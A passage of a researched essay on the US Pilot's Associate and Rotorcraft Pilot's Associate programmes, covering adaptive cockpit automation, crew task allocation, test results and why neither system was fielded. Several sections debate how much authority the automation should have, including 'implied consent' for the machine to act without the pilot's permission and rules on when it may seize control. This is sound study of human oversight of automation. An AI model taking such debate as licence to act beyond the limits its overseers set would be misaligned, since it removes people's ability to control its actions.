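
Pilots also used the scale differently. In the same test condition, one pilot's ratings averaged 2.36 and another's 4.01. If the software simplified the display whenever workload reached 4, the second pilot would often see the simplified display and the first rarely would. Godfroy-Cooper and colleagues also tested additional obstacle warnings that used symbols, spatial sound and vibration. They found no significant effect on average reported workload, although earlier studies had found that these warnings reduced it.

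The Army has since connected this kind of monitoring to a helicopter, according to ExecutiveGov, a news site about US government work. In a demonstration, a monitor that the Army developed with Tiger Tech Solutions sent live data and video from the pilot and the aircraft to a team on the ground. The team can then notice a pilot in difficulty, which is simpler than deciding automatically what to remove from the pilot's screen.

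*Designing Adaptive Automation for Aviation* (Vogl, Atchley and colleagues, 2025) reports a related Army experiment on how much an adaptive system should explain on its display. Twenty-four Army aviators performed four tasks at once on a computer while software offered or imposed automation according to their estimated workload. Some displays showed what the automation was doing and why, and others did not. The explanations increased workload, although the researchers had expected them to reduce it, and the aviators understood the situation better without them. Explanations alone did not significantly increase trust.

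This complicates the case for showing pilots what the software has inferred. An explanation may help a pilot understand a sudden change, but reading it takes attention from other tasks. Vogl and colleagues recommend showing explanations only on request or in selected phases of flight. Their experiment used a simplified set of computer tasks, so the effect on attention could be different in a real cockpit. The helicopter's designers had chosen a compromise. Four small buttons, always visible, carried short labels for the overall mission task and the main task of the pilot, the copilot and the associate.

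## Dividing tasks between the crew and the machine

The helicopter's Cockpit Information Manager (CIM) allocated tasks between the crew and the automation. For each task, it could select only from a set of *permitted allocations* that the crew had approved before the mission.

Miller explains that the crew could also mark one allocation as strongly preferred. The CIM included that preference in its overall score, but a large enough saving in workload could outweigh it. The CIM allocated tasks that had not yet started, which should have limited how often it took a task away from someone partway through.

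### Three ways to send a spot report

Miller's example is the spot report, the message a crew sends after meeting an unexpected threat. The crew might permit three allocations:

- **Copilot alone.** The copilot puts the report together and sends it.
- **Automation with approval.** The software prepares the report, and the copilot gives final approval.
- **Automation alone.** The software prepares and sends the report without asking.

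Miller gives no numbers for this choice, so these are invented. Suppose the crew prefers the copilot to write the report, so automation with approval carries a penalty of 2 and automation alone a penalty of 4. The report adds 4 units to the copilot's workload if the copilot writes it, 1 unit if the copilot only approves it, and nothing if the software sends it. The copilot can handle 10 units, and every unit above that adds 3 to the penalty. The option with the lowest penalty is chosen.

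| Copilot's workload from other tasks | Copilot alone | Automation with approval | Automation alone | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 2 | 4 | Copilot alone |
| 8 | 6 | 2 | 4 | Automation with approval |
| 10 | 12 | 5 | 4 | Automation alone |

In the last row, the copilot has no capacity left even to read a draft, so the software sends the report itself. If the crew had never permitted that, the CIM would have to ask for approval, even though asking would add to the workload. The software can use its workload estimate to reassign tasks only within the limits the crew set in advance.

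A busy copilot may approve the software's draft without reading it properly. Full automation saves the most effort but could pass a sensor error straight to headquarters. If the threat is rifle fire that no sensor has detected, the software has very little to put in the report, so the copilot should probably write it, however busy the cockpit is.

A crew of two also raises the question of whose wishes come first, which did not arise in the single-seat fighter. In Wright Laboratory's proceedings of the 1994 workshop, Miller and Victor Riley suggested that the associate might serve each crew member within that person's area of authority, but only as far as this did not upset the other's plans. In a conflict, it should follow the chain of command. It would also have to make clear whether it was passing on an order from the senior crew member or making its own suggestion, because a copilot can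 turn down a suggestion.

Boeing's team designed automatic task allocation but lacked the time and money to include it in the full-mission simulation, in which crews tested the system in 1998. Those tests therefore provide no evidence on whether crews would have accepted the CIM's choices.

### Correcting the software and switching it off

The simulation included the four task-awareness buttons, which labelled the inferred mission context and the top task of the pilot, the copilot and the associate. They were at the upper right of each crew member's main instrument panel. A crew member who disagreed with a label could press the button and specify a different task. According to Miller, earlier associates had offered no such direct way to see and change the inferred intent.

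Suppose the crew is making a planned attack and the software wrongly starts Actions on Contact. The copilot sees the wrong label, presses the button and selects the attack. This one correction should fix the pages, symbols and map at once. The pilots in the simulation mostly found the buttons useful. But each label showed only the top task, so an error further down the list could stay hidden, and a crew member still had to notice the label during a fight.

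The TAILOR page let a crew switch off an automatic behaviour for the whole mission, whereas a button corrected a single inference. A crew that disliked the moving map could turn off automatic pan and zoom and keep the automatic choice of pages, but it would also lose automatic pan and zoom at times when they would have helped.

The crew had these controls, but Miller wrote that the designers might sometimes sacrifice flexibility, and even the operator's autonomy, for a faster reaction.

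### "The pilot is in charge"

Lizza's group listed several of the fighter programme's rules on authority as "principles of interaction" in Wright Laboratory's proceedings of the 1990 workshop, beginning with "The pilot is in charge." The associate had to save more effort than it took to control, behave predictably, and monitor the pilot without needing to be monitored itself.

The pilot could accept or reject a proposed plan explicitly, with little effort, or make the decision before the mission. The pilot could also answer through action, for example by starting to fly the proposed route. If the pilot ignored the plan, the result had to be predictable, because a busy pilot will often not answer, and the associate must not treat silence as consent on one occasion and refusal on the next.

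McDonnell's software applied the same principle to individual actions and carried out only those that were, in AGARD's words, "authorized for automation". In Lockheed's system, pilots used a program called the Mission Support Tool before a flight to assign various tasks to themselves or the associate for each stage of the mission.

When the pilot's workload rose, the associate was to take on tasks authorised in advance, so the pilot would not necessarily know who was doing what at a given moment. Lizza's group asked whether this confusion was tolerable. Human crews avoid it through an unwritten "contract" that develops over many flights, and the group hoped the Mission Support Tool would provide the basis for a similar one.

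By 1994, some of the same engineers had found that broad principles were hard to turn into software. John Zenyuh and three colleagues at Search Technology worked through an example in Wright Laboratory's later proceedings. Pilots had told them that the system must never seize control. Taken literally, this would require the associate to let an aircraft fly into the ground, so the engineers refined the rule in steps:

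1. The system must never seize control from the pilot.
2. It must never seize flight control, except to save the pilot's life.
3. It must never seize control of thrust or flight management unless the aircraft is about to hit the ground and the pilot can't recover.
4. If the aircraft's path and configuration show that it is about to hit the ground, and recovery demands more than the pilot can physically and mentally manage, the system may recover the aircraft and hold it straight and level.

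The final version is much closer to something a programmer can write. Software can calculate whether an aircraft will hit a hill, but deciding that the pilot can't prevent it is harder, since a pilot flying low on purpose may plan to pull up at the last moment.

Zenyuh's group had also considered having the associate use models of the pilot's workload, intentions and attention to decide when it could act. The group concluded that such models were not effective because they depended on mental states that the software couldn't observe. Pilots said they would more readily accept help triggered by something visible in the situation, such as landing gear that is still up on final approach. The helicopter's CIM fell between these two approaches, because it estimated workload from a task list that depended partly on inferred intent.

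### The case for letting the machine act first

In April 1987, US Air Force researchers gave talks in London and Swansea about sharing work between a pilot and an "electronic crewmember". Both audiences asked whether the pilot was always in charge, whether the two could really be a team, and why the aircraft needed a pilot at all. These questions led the American, British and German air forces to hold workshops on the "human-electronic crew" in 1988 and 1990, and a third followed in 1994.

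The strongest argument for letting the machine act on its own was lack of time. In the Wright Laboratory volume on the 1990 workshop, Terry Emerson and John Reising of Wright-Patterson Air Force Base described an aircraft under attack from several missiles. The pilot sees one missile and maneuvers hard to dodge it, which takes nearly all of the pilot's attention. Meanwhile, the electronic crewmember uses decoys and jamming against the others without waiting for permission. Emerson and Reising called this "implied consent" because the pilot had already accepted the mission and the rules for carrying it out.

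Stephen Selcon and Robert Taylor of the Royal Air Force's medical institute added that asking the pilot to approve every small chore could defeat the purpose of automating those chores just when the pilot was busiest. They wanted the machine's authority to vary with the situation. In quiet periods the machine might ask more often, to keep the pilot involved, and it might take control if the pilot blacked out in a hard turn. They also pointed out that a computer that decides what the pilot sees already has part of the leader's role, regardless of the formal rules.

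Existing fighters offered a modest precedent. Robert Yadrick, Carol Judge and Riley noted that if missiles on one wing of an F-15 had locked on to a target that then moved to the other side, the aircraft transferred the lock to a missile on that side. Pilots liked this because they would have done the same by hand. But this decision is much narrower than choosing tactics, and a pilot can easily learn when to expect it.

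### What test pilots would hand over

Mark Hicks and Ian Ross of British Aerospace put the question to eight of the company's test pilots, who had about 31,400 hours in fast jets between them. They used a ten-step scale of authority, running from the pilot doing everything to the system acting without telling anyone. The pilots disagreed on some points, but Hicks and Ross report roughly these views:

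| Function | Authority most pilots would accept |
|---|---|
| Correcting a fault that doesn't affect performance | The system acts on its own |
| Adapting to damage that does affect performance | The system acts and tells the pilot at once |
| Using defensive aids such as decoys | The system acts and tells the pilot at the same time |
| Moving fuel in a way that changes the aircraft's balance | The system acts only with consent |
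| Turning sharply away from a missile | The system only advises |
| Releasing a weapon | The pilot acts |

The pilots unanimously opposed letting a computer move the controls without warning to evade a missile, though they accepted a spoken "break port". They feared false alarms, enemy deception and physical injury, and Hicks and Ross thought the idea also offended them at a more basic level.

These answers are closer to Emerson and Reising's position than one might expect from the argument over initiative. Most of the pilots would have let the system use its decoys at once, as long as it told them. They objected to losing control of the aircraft's path and weapons. According to Wright Laboratory's 1994 volume, aircrew who watched a demonstration of a British system called the Mission Management Aid reacted similarly. They readily gave it responsibility for fuel and timing, but almost all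 resisted giving it the same responsibility for the aircraft's position and electronic warfare.

The test pilots also opposed changing the division of work during a flight, because changes would come when the pilot was busiest and confusion about who was doing what would do the most harm. They preferred to settle the division on the ground. Their objection applied directly to the kind of allocation that the helicopter's designers later planned, although permitted allocations would at least have limited the surprises. Eight test pilots are a small sample, and Hicks and Ross thought the test pilots' backgrounds might have made them more cautious than pilots then joining squadrons.

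Yadrick, Judge and Riley proposed a compromise with a few clearly defined levels of autonomy:

- **Inactive:** the system monitors and plans but stays silent.
- **Standby:** it speaks up when a condition set by the pilot occurs.
- **Advisor:** it offers assessments and plans but takes no action.
- **Assistant:** it also does tasks that the pilot explicitly gives it.
- **Associate:** it also takes over tasks as events require.

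The pilot could choose any level at any time, and the cockpit would always show the current one. If the system lacked the information to work at that level, it would give the reason and drop to the highest level it could manage. A single level is easier to remember than a separate agreement for each task, but it is cruder, since a crew might reasonably want "Associate" for radio reports and "Advisor" for evasive turns.

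### Trust and its limits

Formal authority doesn't settle how far a pilot will follow a machine's advice. At the 1990 workshop, Riley offered a small mathematical model of this, with every quantity between 0 and 1:

compliance = √((1 − pilot's self-confidence) × trust in the machine)

team accuracy = pilot's accuracy + compliance × (machine's accuracy − pilot's accuracy)

Suppose a pilot is right 70 per cent of the time and a machine 90 per cent. If self-confidence is 0.6 and trust is 0.9, compliance is √(0.4 × 0.9) = 0.6, and the team is right 82 per cent of the time. If damaged sensors then cut the machine's accuracy to 50 per cent and the pilot doesn't notice, compliance stays at 0.6 and the team's accuracy falls to 58 per cent, worse than the pilot alone. Riley also assumed that trust falls faster after failures than it grows after successes, but he had not yet tested the model on people.

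In his later experiments, which he and Miller summarised in the 1994 Wright Laboratory volume, students and airline pilots played a computer game with two simultaneous tasks, one of which they could hand to automation. Workload had no effect on whether they used it. When the automation failed, the students soon stopped relying on it, but more than a third of the airline pilots kept using it throughout the failure. The game was much simpler than combat, but the result weakens the assumption that a human who can override a machine will do so when it is wrong. It also suggests that people don't hand over work simply because they are busy, which is when the CIM would have handed it over for them.

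Hicks and Ross's test pilots thought they would come to trust a system because it was repeatedly "more right" than they were, not because it explained its reasoning. They also wanted to know what the system was doing and to approve some of its actions, though they admitted this might increase their workload.

The workshops left open who should have the final say. One discussion group in 1990 concluded that the pilot could not be in control in all circumstances, and that this was a matter for policy as much as research. Another asked who would be responsible if an unmanned aircraft released a weapon autonomously. Its possible answers included the squadron commander, the president and the software's designer. In 1994, participating aircrew said they would accept an electronic crewmember if it never surprised them and they were always in charge.

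A group at that workshop called for studies of pilots in flight comparing "adaptive" automation, which takes on tasks itself, with "adaptable" automation, which takes on only the tasks the pilot assigns. The helicopter's permitted allocations combined the two, since the crew set the limits and the software chose within them. Later interfaces for uncrewed vehicles relied more on the operator to assign tasks, which could be done by calling a named play.

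## What the Rotorcraft Pilot's Associate tests measured

In February and March 1998, eight pilots flew the Army's associate in Boeing's simulator at Mesa, Arizona, where the team recorded how hard the pilots found the work and what they thought of the software. Boeing then flew the system on a modified Apache between October 1998 and the late summer of 1999. Boeing announced the dates, hours and numbers of flights, but no measurements of how the associate affected the crew.

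### The simulator tests

The eight pilots formed four crews, which trained and flew together as they would in the field. Over two weeks, the pilots averaged 13.9 hours in the classroom and 10.8 in the simulator. The simulator had faithful copies of the helicopter's cockpits and a dome that showed the world outside. People controlled the one to three accompanying helicopters, the friendly artillery and the headquarters on the ground, which could change a crew's orders during a mission.

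Miller describes two kinds of test. Each crew flew 14 part-missions of 20 to 50 minutes, seven with CDAS and seven with AMEP alone. The designers built each part-mission around a particular behaviour of the software or equipment to make sure that the events of interest happened, and accepted that the story around it might be unrealistic. Each crew also flew four full missions of 60 to 90 minutes, two with CDAS and two without, in which they received a commander's objectives and chose their own tactics. The full missions were closer to real use, but no two flights can have posed quite the same problems.

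For the full missions, each crew flew twice with one version and then twice with the other. The team counterbalanced the order, so some crews started with CDAS and others with AMEP alone. If every crew had flown with CDAS second, any drop in workload from practice would have looked like an effect of CDAS. If half the crews fly in each order, the effect of practice cancels out of the averages.

This works only if practice with either version helps equally with the other. A crew that has let the software choose its display pages for two missions may be slower at choosing them by hand afterwards, which would make AMEP look worse than it is. With four crews, presumably two in each order, the team could not have measured such an effect reliably.

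### The NASA-TLX workload scale

An observer can't see how hard a pilot is thinking, so the team asked the pilots. It used the NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX), a standard questionnaire in which people rate six aspects of a task they have just done, usually from 0 to 100:

- **Mental demand:** how much thinking, deciding and searching the task took.
- **Physical demand:** how much pushing, turning and other bodily work it took.
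- **Temporal demand:** how much time pressure they felt.
- **Performance:** how well they think they did, normally with 0 for perfect success and 100 for failure.
- **Effort:** how hard they had to work to perform as they did.
- **Frustration:** how irritated, stressed or discouraged they felt.

In the original version of the index, people also compare the six aspects in all 15 possible pairs and pick the one in each pair that contributed more to their workload. Each aspect's weight is the number of times they picked it. Many researchers skip this step and take the plain average.

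The choice can change the score. Suppose a pilot gives ratings of 80, 30, 70, 40, 60 and 20, in the order of the list. The plain average is 50. With weights of 5, 0, 4, 2, 3 and 1, the score is 64. A TLX score therefore means little by itself, but it is useful for comparing two cockpits when the same people rate both in the same way.

### Workload with and without the associate

Overall workload averaged 57 with AMEP alone and 46 with CDAS, a reduction of about 19 per cent. Miller reports F(1,6) = 11.524. The F value compares the difference between the two versions with how much that difference varied among the pilots. If CDAS had no effect, an F value this large would occur only about 1.5 per cent of the time. Pilots and copilots did not differ significantly in workload or in how much CDAS helped them.

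The 6 in that result matches eight people minus two crew roles, so the analysis seems to have treated the eight pilots as independent cases. But two pilots in the same helicopter fly into the same ambush, so they weren't quite independent. Treating each crew as one case would leave only four cases, which could make the evidence much weaker.

CDAS significantly reduced the ratings for mental demand. The averages for the other five aspects were:

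| Aspect | AMEP alone | With CDAS | Change | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physical demand | 54.5 | 40.3 | −14.2 | Yes |
| Temporal demand | 62.1 | 45.7 | −16.4 | Yes |
| Effort | 62.6 | 48.5 | −14.1 | Yes |
| Frustration | 52.8 | 45.6 | −7.2 | Narrowly missed |
| Performance | 35.0 | 42.1 | +7.1 | No |

The reductions in physical demand and time pressure fit the main aim of the display software, which was to save the crew from calling up pages by hand.

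The performance ratings are harder to interpret. The average was slightly higher with the associate, which on the usual scale would mean that the pilots thought they did slightly worse. But Miller writes that the averages favoured CDAS in every case, which makes sense only if a higher number meant a better performance. The difference was not significant, so it is weak evidence either way. Miller suggests that the pilots judged themselves against what they should have achieved with the cockpit they had. A pilot with better tools might expect more and give the same rating for a better result.

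In a separate questionnaire, the pilots rated from 1 to 5 how effective they were at four mission tasks, including two types of reconnaissance. On average, they rated themselves just over half a point higher with CDAS. This gives some support to Miller's explanation, but the ratings are the pilots' own opinions of how they did.

### A strong comparison

AMEP was already much better than more basic equipment. In another simulation for the programme, four crews flew four realistic scenarios with AMEP and with a baseline package that had less equipment and shorter sensor ranges. Heers and Casper (1998), in *Subjective Measurement Assessment in a Full Mission Scout-Attack Helicopter Simulation*, found that TLX workload was lower with AMEP. The pilots also rated their situation awareness (their grasp of what was happening around them) higher.

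The workload figure of 57 therefore comes from crews who already had better sensors and more automation than ordinary equipment provides, and CDAS reduced their workload by a further 11 points. That is more impressive than the same reduction against a plain cockpit would be. The comparison is also fairer, because the crews had the same advanced equipment with and without CDAS. The total reduction from the baseline package was probably larger, but adding the reductions from the two simulations would not give a reliable figure, because the scenarios differed.

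Heers and Casper also found that situation awareness ratings were lower in scenarios with higher workload, and that three of the six TLX ratings were significantly related to the awareness ratings. If the same was true at Mesa, the crews there probably also understood the battlefield better with CDAS. But the same person gives both ratings at about the same time, and a pilot who feels in control may give good ratings for both, whether or not the feeling is justified.

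The comparison can't show which part of CDAS helped. The crews gained the assessment modules, the six planners and the Cockpit Information Manager (CIM) all at once, and Miller acknowledges that the CIM can't be credited with all the benefits. Automatic task allocation contributed nothing, because the team had not put it in the simulator. Crews could switch off individual display behaviours on the TAILOR page, which would have allowed a more precise test. For example, they could have flown some missions with automatic pan and zoom on and others with it off, but that would have required more missions or more crews.

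### What the pilots thought of the displays

The pilots filled in a questionnaire after their last full mission with each version. They could mark any point on a line from 1 to 5, with a verbal description at each whole number. Before the tests, the team set an average of 3.5 as the standard for satisfactory behaviour. On the usefulness scale, that is halfway between "Of Use" and "Of Considerable Use".

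Three of the four display behaviours met the standard. The fourth was probably window placement or pan and zoom, because the team then set out to improve those two. The pilots wanted windows to open in more predictable and suitable places, and the software needed finer control over the map. The ratings for pan and zoom are not directly comparable with the others, because the pilots rated their situation awareness from "Terrible" to "Excellent" instead of rating the behaviour's usefulness.

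Setting the standard in advance was good practice, since the team couldn't lower it after seeing the results. But the standard was not very high, because a behaviour could pass if half the pilots rated it 3 and half rated it 4.

The pilots also estimated how often they had overridden or corrected each behaviour. The average across all four behaviours was between "Seldom" and "Now and Then", and the pilots reported noticeably fewer corrections for symbol selection than for the rest. These estimates were made from memory and may understate the number of poor choices, since a pilot under fire may put up with an awkward map rather than take the time to fix it.

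In the pilots' opinion, the CIM as a whole "frequently" provided the right information at the right time, and its behaviour was almost always predictable. These results partly reflect the software behind the CIM. Miller and Dorneich point out that a fault in any module of an associate reaches the user through the interface, even though the interface typically took 5 per cent or less of the development effort. For example, if data fusion puts a missile site in the wrong valley, the CIM will zoom in on that valley.

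All eight pilots left every display behaviour on throughout their full missions with CDAS, although they could have switched any of them off. Miller takes this as a sign of trust. It shows that no pilot found a behaviour annoying enough to remove, even on missions lasting up to an hour and a half. But the behaviours were already on, the pilots knew they were there to evaluate them, and each pilot flew only two full missions with CDAS. Records of what pilots switched off after several months of squadron use would be better evidence of whether they trusted it.

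Opinions formed in a simulator are still more useful than opinions about a system pilots have only imagined. According to Miller and Dorneich, users' first ideas about how they wanted to work with an associate often changed after even a fairly short time with a real one. The Mesa pilots had nearly 25 hours of training each and had flown under realistic pressure, whereas the British Aerospace test pilots who opposed changing the division of work in flight were asked about systems they had not used.

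### How well the software recognised Actions on Contact

Intent estimation worked for only one task, Actions on Contact, which is the crew's response to an unexpected threat. The pilots gave an average rating of 4.15 for how often the software started this task when it should have, where 4 means "Frequently" and 5 means "Always". They gave an average of 2.40, between "Seldom" and "Now and Then", for how often it started the task when they meant to continue past a threat.

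These two numbers can't be turned into an accuracy rate, because the pilots' impressions depend on the mission as well as the software. In an invented example, a crew responds to 10 threats and flies past 20 others. The software starts Actions on Contact correctly for nine of the 10 and wrongly for four of the 20, so about 31 per cent of its 13 starts are wrong. If the crew flies past 60 threats instead, the same software, making mistakes at the same rate, will produce 12 wrong starts and only nine right ones, and the crew will find it much more annoying.

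The ratings also combine threats that the sensors detected, which started the task automatically, with fire that no sensor could detect. Miller gives no separate result for the undetected fire, which was the difficult case. The tests are therefore reasonable evidence that pilots could tolerate the way Actions on Contact started, but not that the software could recognise an ambush from the crew's reactions alone.

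The four task-awareness buttons, which showed the inferred tasks and let the crew correct them, did well for such a simple device. The pilots rated the usefulness of each label from 1 to 5:

| Label | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Overall mission task | 4.4 |
| Pilot's main task | 4.3 |
| Copilot's main task | 4.3 |
| Associate's main task | 4.0 |

A rating of 4 meant "Of Considerable Use". Some pilots complained that they had not had enough training with the buttons, so the ratings might have been higher with more practice.

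Miller concludes that pilots can accept an associate that doesn't follow the crew's intent perfectly, and suggests that the buttons and predictable displays helped pilots tolerate its mistakes. This is plausible, but the buttons were part of the associate's cockpit, and the team did not compare crews with and without them.

### The missing performance data

Lower workload is valuable in itself, but the Army also needed to know whether crews fought better. Objective measures could include how quickly a crew reported a threat, how many targets it found and how often the enemy hit the helicopter. Miller wrote in January 1999 that the team was still analysing its performance data and would publish them in a later paper.

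Boeing's test team presented its results at the American Helicopter Society's annual forum that year. Benes and Robertson's *Rotorcraft Pilot's Associate Test Approach and Results for Boeing Simulation* is the most likely source of the objective data. Later summaries tend to cite the pilots' ratings. Miller and Dorneich wrote in 2006 that associate systems had proved able to improve human performance and reduce workload, and cited Miller's work with Matthew Hannen as an example. The January 1999 ratings support the claim about workload, but on performance they provide only the pilots' opinions.

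Even with good objective data, an effect on survival would have been hard to show with so few full missions. The four crews flew 16, eight with CDAS and eight without. Suppose the enemy shot down the helicopter in three of the missions without CDAS and one of the missions with it. If chance alone spread those four losses over the 16 missions, the missions with CDAS would include one loss or none about 28 per cent of the time. The 56 part-missions would be more useful for measuring how crews perform frequent tasks, such as how long they take to find the right display page.

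The pilots also knew which version they were flying and had just spent two weeks learning a system its makers hoped would succeed, which may have made their ratings more generous. Miller and Hannen worked for the two companies that developed the CIM, so they were evaluating their own design. These weaknesses are common in tests of new cockpits, where pilots can't be kept from knowing which version they are flying. They make the direction of the workload result more trustworthy than its exact size.

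### The flight demonstration

The associate first flew on 2 October 1998 at Mesa, in a modified prototype of the AH-64D Apache Longbow. According to Boeing (1998), Chan Morse flew from the rear seat while Jim Adkins monitored the flight from the modified front seat. In two hours of tests, they hovered, flew forwards, sideways and backwards, and reached 155 knots (about 290 kilometres an hour). Boeing said the flight showed that the new cockpit worked as part of the aircraft. The flight did not test the associate's advice. Flights using the associate as the main control for the mission equipment were to begin later that month.

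The work was running late by then. Miller's paper gave July 1998 as the start of the flight demonstration. After the first flight, Boeing planned full demonstrations at the Army's Yuma Proving Ground in Arizona for January and February 1999, but the public demonstrations took place that summer.

By 26 July 1999, when the Army and Boeing unveiled the system at Yuma, the prototype had flown for more than 90 hours, and Boeing planned about 50 more. The programme included simulated combat missions, flights with advanced night-vision sensors, and a demonstration of a fly-by-wire control system, which sends the pilot's commands to the controls electronically. Some of the flying therefore tested equipment that had little to do with the associate's reasoning.

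In October 1999, Boeing reported that two months of tests at Yuma were complete and that the aircraft had made more than 91 successful sorties, but it did not define a successful sortie. Miller and Dorneich report a similar number, more than 90 flight tests, but over twelve months, so Boeing's count probably includes flights before the Yuma tests. If the sorties cover the same period as the 140 hours, the average flight lasted about an hour and a half, about as long as the longest full missions in the simulator.

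Boeing also counted more than 44 demonstration flights in July and August. Reporters, officials and military leaders had come to Yuma to fly in the aircraft, so at least some of these flights were for visitors. If the 91 flights include these 44, nearly half were demonstrations. Demonstrations can show that a system is reliable enough to show visitors, but they are a poor way to compare a crew's work with and without it.

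The functions Boeing described included:

- planning routes and calculating fuel
- helping to fly the aircraft
- identifying targets and ranking them
- choosing battle positions
- passing targets to other members of the team
- responding to spoken commands

This list is broader than the one the pilots rated in the simulator, but Boeing described what the system did without giving a success rate for any function, a figure for workload in the air, or a count of false starts for Actions on Contact. The team had planned to correct those false starts, along with the window and map problems, before the flights, but Boeing did not say whether the corrections worked.

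Flying the system was still a harder test in some respects, because a simulator can supply the software with clean, well-timed sensor reports, whereas a real helicopter vibrates and its sensors produce errors. More than 90 sorties are good evidence that the associate could operate on a real aircraft. Whether it reduced a crew's workload as much in flight as in the simulator is a separate question, and the best source for an answer is Robertson's May 2000 technical paper, *Flight Demonstration of an Associate System*.

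When Boeing unveiled the associate in July 1999, it said the technology was still in development and needed more tests before the Army could field it.

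## Why neither system was fielded

Neither the Air Force nor the Army appears to have published its reasons for not putting an associate into service. The explanations come from the people who ran the programmes, reviewers at the time and later histories. These sources give good evidence that the fighter system had serious technical gaps. The helicopter system had fewer known faults, and work on it most likely stopped because the Army had paid for a demonstration and no aircraft programme had agreed to buy the result.

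### Gaps in the technology

The best evidence on the fighter system comes from Sheila Banks, Wright Laboratory's chief engineer on the project, and Carl Lizza, its programme manager. In June 1991, while the work was still going on, they wrote that the design often needed technology that did not exist. They thought there had been too little research on reasoning with uncertain information, on modelling pilots and on tools for building the software. They knew the system well, but they had some reason to emphasise these gaps, because one of the programme's official purposes was to find gaps for researchers to fill.

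According to Brachman, Gunning and Burke (2020) in *DARPA's Impact on AI*, the software had no general method of geometric reasoning, that is, of recognising a manoeuvre and projecting where it would leave the aircraft.

In a hypothetical air combat example, an enemy fighter flying at 250 metres a second starts turning at 6 degrees a second. After five seconds it has turned 30 degrees, and its motion so far is the same whether it is about to straighten out or keep turning. Fifteen seconds later, the two possible positions are about 2.7 kilometres apart, and advice that suits one could be dangerous in the other. Lockheed's rule for circling a Doppler radar did not have this problem, because a missile site stays in one place and the program only had to check the site's current angle.

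Conflicting advice was also a problem, but it probably did not stop the programme. According to Brachman and colleagues, Lockheed's engineers had carefully checked that the five expert systems could communicate, but when they first ran all five together, each pursued its own strategy and the pilot received contradictory advice. The team responded with the plan-goal graph, which gave the systems a common set of goals.

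Slow computers are also a weak explanation. The Good Science Project reports that the managers of Strategic Computing expected small computers to be fast enough by 1993, and that hardware improved about as quickly as they had hoped.

Faster processors could not supply missing functions, however. According to AGARD's account, even McDonnell's Demonstration 3 lacked the depth it needed to be robust. This assessment came from the programme's own staff, so it is strong evidence that the associate was not ready in 1991, but it doesn't explain why nobody paid to finish it. Pilots' dislike of the tactical planner may be part of the reason.

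These explanations fit the Rotorcraft Pilot's Associate less well. It flew on a real aircraft and reduced crews' reported workload in the simulator. Another round of development could probably have reduced its known faults, such as starting Actions on Contact during a planned attack.

### Showing that the software was safe

Before an air force puts new software in its aircraft, engineers have to *verify* that it meets its specification and *validate* that it does what its users need. Banks and Lizza wrote that knowledge-based systems lacked techniques for both, and that this was quickly becoming a problem for the programme. In his evaluation of the 31 papers in the AGARD volume, Edward Gliatti similarly concluded that the methods had to improve before developers could prove that such systems worked and persuade users to accept them.

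Part of the difficulty is that rules that are correct individually can conflict when they apply at the same time. One rule may call for the pilot to descend when a missile radar appears, and another for a climb when there is high ground ahead. A tester has to find out what happens when both conditions are true. A system with 2,000 rules, DARPA's estimate of the average in 1983, has almost two million pairs of rules and about 1.3 billion groups of three. Most of these never interact, but someone has to establish which ones do.

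The tester also needs a list of situations to try. In *Abnormal Situation Management in Petrochemical Plants*, the Honeywell researchers Cochran, Miller and Bullemer guessed that designers of a military associate could list perhaps 25 per cent of the possible problems in advance, because an enemy works to create new ones. If that is roughly right, a system could pass every test its designers devised and still meet mostly unfamiliar problems in combat.

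Specifications were another weak point. At the Lisbon symposium, Gliatti asked how a team that kept rebuilding its prototype could maintain good documentation. The reply was that the team should write a specification before each prototype, a report after it, and a description of the finished design at the end. This preserves a history of the work, but the final specification describes what the engineers had already built, so checking the software against it proves little.

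Adaptive Tactical Navigation was a smaller Air Force project whose software chose among a fighter's navigation sensors and diagnosed their faults. It had the opposite problem, because its engineers had to specify every function in detail at the start, and much of that paperwork became obsolete once they tried to write the code. In the AGARD volume, they recommended developing such systems in repeated cycles instead.

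Testing by flying many missions takes a long time. If *p* is the chance of a dangerous error on one mission, the chance of flying *n* missions without an error is:

(1 − p)ⁿ

Testers need about 3,000 consecutive missions without a dangerous error to be 95 per cent confident that such errors occur on fewer than one mission in 1,000. If none of the helicopter's 91 sorties included a dangerous error, that would still be consistent with an error on about 3 per cent of missions, even if the sorties had closely resembled combat.

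All this is good evidence that getting approval was an obstacle, but weaker evidence that it was the reason neither system was fielded. Nobody seems to have submitted either associate for approval as standard equipment, so no authority had the chance to reject it. The Army allowed the Rotorcraft Pilot's Associate to fly on a test aircraft, where trained test crews can accept risks that an operational squadron can't.

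Engineers now test combat software in stages. The Aviationist's *Lockheed Martin Tests Missile Evasion AI on X-62 VISTA* (2026) reports on AI agents that flew missile-evasion manoeuvres on a modified F-16, much the kind of geometric problem that the Pilot's Associate could not solve. According to Aerospace America, the agents trained in simulations with varied conditions so that they would adapt to the behaviour of a real aircraft. The best agents moved on to more realistic simulations, where students at the test pilot school sat in the cockpit and watched. At least five then flew the real aircraft, over about half a dozen flights. Lockheed Martin says the tests proved that people can safely monitor, understand and control such agents in real time. These flights on a research aircraft support that claim for the manoeuvres flown, but approving the software for a fleet would take far more testing.

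### The cost of the knowledge

An associate also needs a detailed model of its crew's work, and experts have to write it. The engineers on the navigation project said that gathering this knowledge was one of their hardest tasks. Some sensors were so new that no pilot had experience with them, so the team filled the gaps with simulation, extrapolation and intuition. It also used its own judgement to choose the probabilities with which the program diagnosed faults. The Pilot's Associate covered much more than navigation, so its engineers presumably had even more knowledge to gather. Shalin, Levi and Perschbacher's *Learning Pilot Tactics for Pilot's Associate* (1990) describes Honeywell's attempts to automate the work, which suggest that the effort involved worried people at the time.

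The model would have needed updating as new weapons, sensors and enemy tactics changed what a pilot should do. DARPA had liked expert systems because their owners could change a rule quickly, but in an aircraft each change might require new tests. A correction that took an afternoon to write could then take months to reach a squadron.

No published figure separates the cost of this knowledge from that of the rest of the software. Cochran and colleagues put the acceptable initial cost of a military associate at "$10M?" (the question mark is in the original). They also describe the military systems as collections of custom modules running on custom hardware, which are expensive to build. Cost is therefore a plausible reason why the services hesitated, but there is no evidence that either service worked out a price and decided it was too high.

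### No aircraft waiting for it

The fighter programme had aims that it could achieve without equipping an aircraft or finding a customer. One was to give DARPA a practical setting in which to test and guide its work on speech, knowledge-based systems and parallel computing, according to *The Pilot's Associate* (1987), an engineering paper from the programme's second year.

The obvious aircraft for the associate was the Advanced Tactical Fighter, whose contract had led Lockheed and McDonnell to share the associate's cost. In one article, Air & Space Forces Magazine listed the associate among coming cockpit technologies and predicted that the fighter would be ready in the mid-1990s.

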